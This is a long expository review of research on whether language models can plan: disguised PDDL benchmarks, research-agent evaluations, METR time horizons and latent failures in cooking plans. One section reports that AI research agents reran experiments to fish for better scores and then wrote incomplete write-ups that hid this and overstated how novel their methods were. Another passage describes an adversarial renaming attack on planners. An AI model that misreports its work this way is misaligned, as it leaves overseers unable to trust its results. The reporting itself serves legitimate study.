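Models may also have seen the solutions to older tasks in training. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on tasks from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The best two solved 63.4%. Even models without reasoning training did well on a set of elevator tasks, so the researchers suspected that those tasks were in the training data. They could not tell whether the models were reasoning or recalling solutions.

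Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp designed their study to avoid both problems. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt, without tools such as a code interpreter, and VAL checked the result. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

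The table compares two models with Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three classical planners in the study. The planner needs only one column because renaming doesn't affect it.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5, ordinary | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
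| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total of 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

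Gemini 3.1 Pro and the planner Scorpion Maidu seem to have performed about equally well. Gemini solved 11 more ordinary tasks and three fewer disguised ones, but these margins are small for a single attempt per task, and a second run might reverse its overall lead. Gemini even solved four more Transport tasks under random names than under the real ones, which was probably luck. Using the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than any model did.

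Results also varied widely between domains. The models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats many times. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles as they collect samples and transmit data, Gemini solved about half as many tasks as the planner. It also solved fewer tasks than the planner in Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the goal unreachable.

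Gemini's nine failures in Miconic are more surprising. All three planners solved all 45 tasks, and the method is simple, since an elevator can carry passengers one at a time. But the largest task has 470 passengers, and plans can exceed 1,400 steps. Gemini may have lost its place or run out of room, rather than failed to find a method. Long plans don't always cause failure, though, since GPT-5 wrote a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps.

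OpenAI's models gained this ability only recently. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks in either version. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random ones. GPT-5 solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with random ones. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump to GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning, which fits the earlier improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview.

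The models use far more computation than the planners. Each planner ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, the only open model in the study, needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips to run. Classical planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, a harder problem that the study did not test.

### When a model recognizes the disguise

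New tasks prevent a model from recalling a published solution, but the eight domains are not new. A model that recognizes a task as Sokoban can use whatever it has learned about Sokoban, even if every name is a random string.

In its written reasoning on disguised tasks, Gemini regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but it never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Corrêa and colleagues found that the disguise led Gemini to solve seven fewer tasks in each group. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. If its success depended on recognition, the loss should have been much larger in the domains it never identified.

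That is good evidence against recognition as the main explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because a model could use what it knows about a domain without naming the domain in its written reasoning. Recognition can also involve more than shallow recall. To see that a set of meaningless symbols describes a box-pushing puzzle, a model has to work from the rules rather than the names, which is part of what the test was meant to measure. But once it has recognized the puzzle, it may follow a strategy it learned in training instead of working one out.

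Random strings can even make a disguised task easier to recognize. Kharlapenko and colleagues disguised Blocksworld in 15 ways, one of which used random strings. Given that version, QwQ explicitly identified the task as Blocksworld and translated the strings back. Its reasoning then took about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers concluded that some version of disguised Blocksworld had probably been in its training data. They didn't see QwQ recognize the task in the other disguises, which used ordinary words.

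Scores on PlanBench's disguised tasks are harder to compare between models from different years because the tasks have been public since 2022, along with papers explaining what each word stands for. A high score is now weaker evidence that a model can plan in unfamiliar terms than it would have been in 2023.

### Why a 2026 study still found a large drop

In October 2026, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi reported a much bigger effect than Corrêa and colleagues had found. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, they took 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the names for actions and facts with meaningless ones.

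| Share of names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The model always answered, but as more names changed, more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions whose preconditions didn't hold. The tasks were the same each time, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop. The drop looks gradual, as if each familiar name helped a little, but 40 tasks are too few to establish its exact shape.

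Debnath and colleagues also used far easier tasks than Corrêa and colleagues, with at most eight blocks and solutions of no more than about ten steps. The results most likely differ because of the model and how much it could write. They used Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 without the training that reasoning models receive. They limited its output to 2,048 tokens and told it to reason through the changes of state but return only the final list of actions.

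QwQ, from the same family, used an average of about 3,600 tokens on ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 16,000 on disguised ones, about eight times this study's limit of 2,048. Corrêa and colleagues set no limit of their own, and Gemini sometimes used more than 60,000. If a model needs thousands of tokens to get used to new names, a test that cuts it off at 2,048 mostly measures how well it plans before it has got used to them. The results are informative about small models that have to answer quickly. Debnath and colleagues didn't test the strongest models and make no claim about them.

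Even for Qwen 2.5-72B, the exact figures are unreliable. When the researchers tested it on separate samples of 40 ordinary and 40 disguised tasks, it solved 30% of the ordinary ones and 35% of the disguised ones. The ordinary score was less than half the 67.5% in the main experiment, and disguising the tasks did not appear to lower the score. They note this odd result but do not explain it. Other conventional models also did worse in tests with renamed terms, so the direction of the main result is credible, but its size could easily differ in another sample.

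### How much reliance on wording remains

One way to compare the models is to divide each one's disguised score by its ordinary score, which shows how much of its success remains when the names change.

| Model | Tasks | Solved, ordinary | Solved, disguised | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600, PlanBench | 206 | 26 | 13% |
| o1-preview | 600, PlanBench | 587 | 317 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360, Corrêa and colleagues | 157 | 93 | 59% |
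| GPT-5 | 360, Corrêa and colleagues | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360, Corrêa and colleagues | 245 | 231 | 94% |

The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty and in how they are disguised, so small differences in results between them mean little, but the overall change is too large to be explained by these mismatches. GPT-4 depended heavily on familiar wording, whereas familiar wording cannot explain most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance. GPT-5 falls in between, losing a quarter of its successes when the wording is unfamiliar.

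Corrêa and colleagues found that even the best model, Gemini, wrote substantially more reasoning when the names in a task were disguised. A company that restricts a model's reasoning to save time or money could therefore see a bigger drop in performance on disguised tasks than these figures suggest.

Success can also depend heavily on the particular names used, which an average over random names hides. QwQ's success rate ranged from 5% to 47% across the sets of names that Kharlapenko and colleagues tried. It did better when the new names were an incoherent mixture and worst when they formed a coherent story, such as planting and harvesting a garden, apparently because a plausible wrong meaning is harder to set aside than no meaning.

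In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to rename the terms in planning tasks so that other models would fail to solve them. The small model earned a reward whenever a target model's plan failed, and extra reward for names whose meanings were far from the originals. After training, its vocabularies cut the success of reasoning models by more than 70%, far more than random renaming did, and they also worked on models it had not trained against. The target models still seemed to understand the rules of the renamed tasks, but their reasoning got worse and they corrected fewer of their own mistakes.

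Nobody would come across such a vocabulary by chance, so this result is weak evidence about everyday use. It does show that names still affected the reasoning models in the study, whereas they don't affect a classical planner. Real tasks often have unhelpful names, such as part numbers, project code names and database fields that no longer hold what their labels suggest. On the evidence so far, a strong model that can reason at length can usually cope with meaningless names. Misleading names are a greater risk, and replacing them with accurate ones before asking for a plan is a simple precaution.

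## Can models plan work for which no procedure has been written?

Formal planning tasks state all their rules, so a solver can work out what each action will do before taking it. In research and engineering, by contrast, nobody can list every experiment worth trying, the result of an experiment is unknown until someone runs it, and the goal may be as loose as "find something worth publishing". Corrêa and colleagues found that strong models can plan from rules alone, but someone had already written those rules.

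In 2026, language models failed at some tasks for which nobody had written a procedure, but had remarkable success at others. If they depended on written procedures, they should have failed at all of them. One hypothesis is that success now depends more on whether someone can check the result than on whether someone has written up the method.

### Inventing a training method

InnovationEval, run by the research group Epoch AI, is close to a direct test of the view. AI agents had to invent a new way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a computer for running programs, and keeps working without a person directing each step. The agents had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

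The standard of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

Owen and Bye scored each new method by how much of SDPO's improvement over the existing method it achieved. If the existing method scored 50 points and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would get 15%. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared methods after similar training time. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods available to Sol. Fable 5 reached 2%, which amounts to no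 improvement, according to the full report by Owen (2026).

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, developers released two newer models whose training text probably included the SDPO paper. Both did better. GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for the name SDPO and got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the original paper's results.

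This is a more direct test than most because it separates recall from discovery. People had found a good method, so the task was possible. Models whose training data probably included a description of the method did better than the others, as the view predicts.

But the newer models were probably more capable in general, which could explain part of their lead. Owen and Bye avoided this problem in one comparison by giving Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. Even with this written description, Fable 5 fell short of the paper's result, so some of the failures without a description may also have come from poor execution.

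The test also measures invention as much as planning, since an agent could organize its experiments sensibly and never have the right idea. SDPO is a single method that worked well enough to publish, while human researchers also try many ideas that fail. A low score shows that the agents did not match a successful research project, which is a high bar.

### How the agents overstated their results

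Both agents reported more success than they had achieved. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Training involves some randomness, so the best of several runs usually scores higher than the method's true average. If scores for the same method typically vary by one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

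The transcripts show that both agents recognized this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's write-up left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell to what extent this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

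Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the agent's reasoning showed that it had started from that work. Most of the statements were true but incomplete, and they would have misled a reader. A person therefore has to check every result, which makes it less useful to hand the research to an agent.

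### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web to write its own paper on each question. The researchers who had submitted the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

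| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for data in tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The authors rejected both papers. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the research directions they proposed closely resembled those in the original papers. Originality received the highest mark in the table. If the agents had been unable to go beyond written procedures, that mark should have been among the lowest.

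Both agents followed up their ideas poorly. They tested promising hypotheses on small datasets, some of them made up or picked by hand, and then presented the negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten of the 144 hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They also finished early, with more than half of the model budget unspent.

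These look like planning failures. A planner that reaches a dead end should go back to an earlier decision and try another branch. The agents backtracked on small choices but seldom on important ones. Feedback didn't solve this. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

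The study is small, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on the work, compared with the agents' six days. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model probably did not cause them. *InnovatorBench*, which tested older models on 20 research tasks, had already found impatience, poor use of resources and overreliance on template-like reasoning.

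AI systems have had papers accepted elsewhere. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and the ACL conference accepted a paper that another system, Zochi, produced with some human help. Kirgis and colleagues give these results little weight because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

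### A new algorithm for 3-SAT

The best evidence that models can go beyond written procedures comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each used internal models to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. No source could have contained the solution, because the hypothesis said that no algorithm could solve 3-SAT in subexponential time.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle whose variables can each be true or false. A formula combines these variables in groups of three, such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)", and the question is whether some choice of values makes every group true. Setting a and c to true does so in this example. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n variables, or more than 10³⁰ for 100 variables, so trying them all quickly becomes infeasible.

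Researchers had found faster methods, but these still took exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that this is unavoidable in the worst case. It would mean that, for some constant δ > 0, every algorithm needs at least roughly 2^(δn) steps on the hardest formulas (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that beats this bound. The notation o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, going from 100 variables to 10,000 would raise it only from 10 to 100. The algorithm also counts how many solutions a formula has, which is a harder problem. The result is about how running time grows, so the algorithm isn't necessarily faster on formulas of practical size.

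An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The proof also exists in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks each step, much as VAL does for plans.

The model drew on existing work. The paper cites 92 works, including several on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system with no obvious connection to 3-SAT. But mathematicians also build new proofs from known techniques, and combining existing tools into an algorithm that many researchers believed impossible goes well beyond reproducing a written procedure.

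Another success came in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a major conjecture in geometry connected to the 80-year-old unit distance problem. Successes like these show that models can find new routes, but they don't show how often, because companies have less reason to announce their models' failures.

### How long a task can models complete?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a task would take a skilled person. Its "time horizon" is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve has this form:

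```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (ln h − ln t)))
```

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models reached a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work. A person who spends more than three working days on one is unlikely to be following instructions from a web page, although much of the knowledge needed for each part is online.

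The exact figure is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. An advance from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

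Models do worse on the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If 46% is close enough to half, the horizon on this work is about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the gap at a factor of 33 at an 80% success rate. That factor is rough because the METR-style horizons behind it were estimated from a general capability index.

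The problem also appears outside OpenAI's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for its employees. Real tasks often depend on things the instructions leave out, such as what a colleague will do with the result.

### Does it matter more whether someone can check the result?

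Checking is likely to matter both in training and while a model works. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and is much easier when a program can tell whether an answer is right. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks are common. An agent that can test its attempts as it works also doesn't need to know in advance which approach will succeed, because it can try another when one fails.

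METR found similar limits when its researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judging what is worth measuring. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

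But the InnovationEval task had a numerical score, and the agents still failed. This is a serious problem for the simple form of the hypothesis. In a test by the company Prime Intellect, agents beat the human baseline on another training task, the NanoGPT speedrun, where the goal is to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. Both tasks involve improving how models learn, and both produce a numerical score.

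The speedrun has a better check, though. Its rules require an improvement to be large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, whereas agents in InnovationEval could make a useless method look better by rerunning it. The tasks also differ. The winning changes in the speedrun adjusted the optimizer, the part of the training program that updates the model, and many refined familiar techniques, while InnovationEval required an idea as good as SDPO.

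OpenAI's figures also fit the hypothesis poorly. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Such code is fairly easy to check, since engineers can run it, test its output and measure its speed. Monitoring often follows a routine, such as watching certain numbers and reporting when one goes wrong. A familiar procedure therefore still seems to help more than a checkable result, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two kinds of task may also differ in difficulty.

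Being able to check a requirement helps only if the agent does so. In another counterexample, Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a strict limit on the length of the paper, and both agents broke it even though length is very easy to check.

Sorting the results by both factors gives a clearer picture than either gives alone.

| How people check the result | Method described in writing | Method not described |
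|---|---|---|
| A program gives a reliable answer | Models solve nearly all PlanBench tasks | Models find the 3-SAT algorithm and disprove the geometry conjecture |
| Experiments give a noisy score | Newer models do better on InnovationEval but don't match SDPO | GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 15% of SDPO's gain; Fable 5 reaches 2% |
| Someone has to judge | GPT-5.6 Sol writes wikiHow-style plans that another model judges valid 92% of the time | Experts reject both research papers; METR finds none of the evaluation designs useful |

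Models have managed some very hard work without a written method when a reliable automatic check was available. When there is no such check, they do far better on tasks that people have described. A good check seems to replace much of what a written procedure would provide, probably because mistakes along the way need not ruin the result. The hypothesis is therefore about half right. The check matters most for new work, but written procedures still matter a great deal wherever checking is slow, noisy or a matter of opinion.

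The table compares different models on tasks that vary widely in difficulty, and the two top-right results are successes that companies chose to announce. A better experiment would give the same agents the same research question twice, once with an automatic score and once without.

Researchers are also trying to turn matters of judgement into things a program can test. Models' research ideas often look plausible but don't work, so Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that carries them out automatically. People still do most of the judging. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people decide which ideas and results to pursue.

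Models may get better at planning work that has no written procedure. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because people have to decide what counts as success, which also makes the tasks hard to train on.

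## How can a plan be wrong when every step looks right?

A kitchen robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, cuts vegetables for a salad on the same unwashed board, and serves the meal. Each step appears in ordinary recipes, and the robot can carry it out. But the raw chicken leaves bacteria on the board, and the vegetables pick them up. Because the salad is served raw, the bacteria reach the plate.

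No single step contains the mistake, because whether a step is good depends on what happened earlier. Cutting vegetables on a board, for example, is a good step only if the board is clean. The bogus plan for the three blocks goes wrong in the same way, but it stops when the hand can't lift A. The chicken plan runs to the end, and the problem appears only when somebody falls ill.

### Immediate, latent and irreversible failures

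*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses the chicken salad to distinguish several kinds of failure. An immediate failure is a step whose preconditions don't hold, such as chopping a lettuce that is still in the fridge. The robot can't carry out the step, so it detects the failure at once and can try something else.

A latent failure breaks no precondition and produces no error message. Someone who forgets the baking powder can mix and bake a cake as usual, and learns of the mistake when the cake doesn't rise. The term comes from safety engineering, where James Reason used it in 1990 for errors that do no harm until they combine with something else to cause an accident.

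Some latent failures are also irreversible, so no later action can fix them. A cook who forgets to salt the soup can add salt at the table, but washing the board after cutting the vegetables doesn't make the vegetables safe. Whether a failure is irreversible depends partly on the goal and the supplies. The robot could cook the contaminated vegetables if the goal weren't a salad, or throw them away and start again if the kitchen had more.

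The distinction matters because developers often build agents that act, watch for errors and make a new plan when one occurs. This works for immediate failures, but a latent failure produces no error for the agent to react to, and by the time the consequences appear it may be too late to replan.

### One hundred recipes

To measure how common each kind of failure is, Lu and colleagues took 100 cooking tasks from the how-to sites wikiHow and Instructables, ranging from custard yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes. They built a simulated kitchen with 262 objects and 77 actions, each with preconditions and effects, as in PDDL. GPT-5.4 drafted most of the definitions from two worked examples, and the researchers corrected them.

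Six models each received a goal, a list of objects and their locations, and the full definitions of the actions. Each had to write the whole plan in one attempt. The tasks involve 26.6 actions on average, far more than the number of steps in a typical recipe, because the plan has to include actions like walking to the cabinet and opening it.

A program called an executor then checked each plan in two stages. First, it went through the plan as a validator would, recording every broken precondition as an immediate failure. As it did so, it marked any surface that raw meat or an unwashed vegetable touched as contaminated, along with any other food that then touched that surface. After the last step, it searched the kitchen for latent failures, such as contaminated or uncooked food on the plate or a stove that was still on.

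The table shows how many of the 100 plans from three commercial models had each kind of failure.

| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Average failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 | 2.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 3.70 |

The other three models, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 27B, did worse. Only two of their 300 plans were flawless.

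Plans with no immediate failure are the most worrying, because a robot could carry them out to the end without any error message. Half of these plans had latent failures when written by GPT-5.4 (13 of 26) or Gemini 3 Flash (17 of 34). Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower rate, with latent failures in 4 of 15.

A test that recorded only immediate failures would also rank the models differently. GPT-5.4 had fewer immediate failures than Claude Opus 4.6, but it had latent failures in nearly twice as many plans, and in more plans than any of the open models.

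Contamination spread by contact caused the most common latent failures. In one of GPT-5.4's plans, the robot picks up raw bacon at step 14 and bread at step 46 without washing its hands in between. A reader could easily miss the connection because the steps are so far apart. Other plans left out precautions that recipe writers take for granted, such as washing vegetables, or steps needed once the food is ready, such as turning off the oven.

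These tasks are among the best documented, so the results complicate the first part of the view. Recipe writers assume the reader knows to wash a cutting board, and Lu and colleagues note that recipes rarely mention such precautions. A model trained on recipes may therefore omit them too. A human cook takes these precautions without thinking, but a robot that follows the plan exactly does not.

A language model gave GPT-5.6 Sol its much higher score on wikiHow procedures after judging only short summaries of the steps. At that level of detail, most plans wouldn't specify which board to use, so a judge couldn't mark the choice wrong.

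The number of immediate failures in SIMMER is a poor measure of whether a human cook could use the plans. The most common ones came from ignoring physical restrictions that a person wouldn't face. For example, the simulated robot can hold only one object at a time, so it can't pick up an egg while holding a bowl. The latent failures are more relevant to a real kitchen, although the executor requires some steps that many home cooks usually skip, such as washing an egg before cracking it.

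The models also could not see the results of their actions, and GPT-5.4 ran at a low reasoning setting. Lu and colleagues ran the tests in March 2026. Developers have since released newer versions of all three commercial models, so the exact failure rates are probably out of date.

### What happens when a model checks its own plan

Lu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the failures without giving the models outside help. In the first, the model revised its own draft using a checklist of common errors. In the second, which they call counterfactual foresight simulation, the model had to work out what each action would change before adding it to the plan, and revise the action if it would cause a problem.

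| Model | Plans with any failure: draft / revised / foresight | Plans with latent failures: draft / revised / foresight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 / 65 / 46 | 56 / 14 / 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 / 73 / 76 | 32 / 29 / 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 / 56 / 48 | 29 / 16 / 20 |

Both methods helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 a great deal. For latent failures in these two models, a single revision worked about as well as foresight. Foresight's overall advantage comes from better results on immediate failures. In the bacon plan, foresight led GPT-5.4 to handle the bread and cheese before touching the bacon, which removed the hazard without extra washing.

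Gemini 3 Flash gained much less. Revision reduced its failing plans from 83 to 73 but raised the average number of failures per plan from 2.47 to 3.01. Two of the open models hardly improved under either method, but foresight reduced DeepSeek's failing plans from 99 to 74.

The improvements may come partly from hints in the prompts. The checklist included unwashed hands, unwashed vegetables and heat sources left on. The foresight prompt gave the example of using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables. Both came close to revealing what the executor would check. The foresight runs also used more reasoning, with GPT-5.4 on its high setting instead of its low one.

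Another experiment with GPT-5.4 tested two parts of the foresight prompt separately. The instruction to keep track of the state, on its own, cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at about 1.1. The instruction to look for hazards, on its own, halved latent failures to 0.55 and barely changed immediate failures. GPT-5.4 evidently had enough knowledge of food safety to avoid many of these mistakes once reminded, so much of the problem seems to have been that it didn't apply this knowledge unprompted. A reminder helps only users who already know which hazards to mention.

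In a method called ReAct, the model takes one action at a time and sees the result. This feedback nearly eliminated GPT-5.4's immediate failures, which fell to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The executor reported impossible actions but not unhygienic ones, and the extra actions the model took to recover from errors created new opportunities for contamination. Only 10% of its plans were free of failures, compared with 13% without feedback.

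### How errors add up in long plans

A plan with many steps can be unreliable even if each step is almost certain to be right. Suppose every step has the same probability p of being correct, and errors are independent, meaning that an error in one step doesn't affect the chance of an error in another. The probability that a plan of n steps contains no errors is then:

```
P(no errors) = pⁿ
```

The table gives the results for plans of three lengths. The middle one, 27 steps, is about the average in SIMMER.

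| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 27 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 76% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 25% | 0.6% |

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, about a quarter of its 27-step plans contain an error. At 95%, three-quarters do. A reader who checked individual steps from the plans at 95% would find 19 out of 20 correct and might well conclude that the plans were good.

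The independence assumption simplifies the calculation but doesn't fit real plans well. GPT-5.4 averaged 2.86 failures per plan in SIMMER, or roughly one for every nine actions. If those failures had been independent, about 5% of its plans would have had none, but the actual figure was 13%. The same calculation predicts 7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 2% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the actual figures were 17% and 11%. Failures cluster in some plans, which leaves more plans than expected with none. This is probably partly because plans differ in length.

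One mistake can also produce several failures. The executor counts every contaminated ingredient separately, so a single dirty board can add three or four failures. Claude Opus 4.6 had 106 latent failures, but they were all in 29 plans.

The formula also treats every error as fatal, although an agent can notice and correct some errors, and others do no harm. On the other hand, it assumes that step 90 is as easy as step 9. If a model has more to keep track of as the plan gets longer, the formula will overestimate the chance that a long plan succeeds. It is more useful as a warning about length than for predicting how often a particular model will fail.

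### How far a plan runs before it breaks

Counting how many steps of a plan can be executed gives more information than marking the plan pass or fail. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) did this for Blocksworld and for Logistics, a domain in which trucks and planes deliver packages. It used the validator VAL to find the first action in each plan whose preconditions didn't hold.

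On average, only the first 2.65 actions of a model's plan could run, while a classical planner's plans for the same tasks averaged 8.4 actions. Few plans failed at the third or fourth action, though. The weaker models failed at the first action more than half the time. The stronger models wrote many plans that ran to the end, and most of their other plans also failed at the first action.

This is further evidence against the idea that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. If each step had a 90% chance of being right, 10% of plans would fail at the first step, 9% at the second, 8.1% at the third and so on, with no large group failing at the start. Armony and colleagues also found no clear decline in the quality of actions from the beginning of a plan to the end. One possible explanation is that these models often misread the starting situation. In the study's example, a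 small model begins by taking block A off block C, although A isn't on C.

The researchers conclude that the plans show no clear evidence of reasoning. The average is weaker support for this than it seems, because it combines results from very different models, some of them tiny.

| Model | Valid Blocksworld plans | Average executable opening actions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1% | 0.33 |
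| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 1.12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 4.15 |
| o4-mini | 94% | 4.79 |

o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, solved nearly all the Blocksworld tasks. Its average is below 5 only because many of the tasks need just a few actions. In Logistics, where plans are longer, it solved 64%, and an average of 9.39 actions could run.

A plan may fail to reach its goal even when every action in it is possible. In about a third of the combinations of model and prompt that Armony and colleagues examined in Blocksworld, fewer than half of the fully executable plans reached the goal. The rest left the blocks in the wrong place.

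### Constraints that have to hold together

In travel planning, a mistake may lie in the plan as a whole rather than in any single step or pair of steps. A traveller can choose a reasonable flight, hotel and restaurants, book each one successfully, and still find that together they cost more than the budget.

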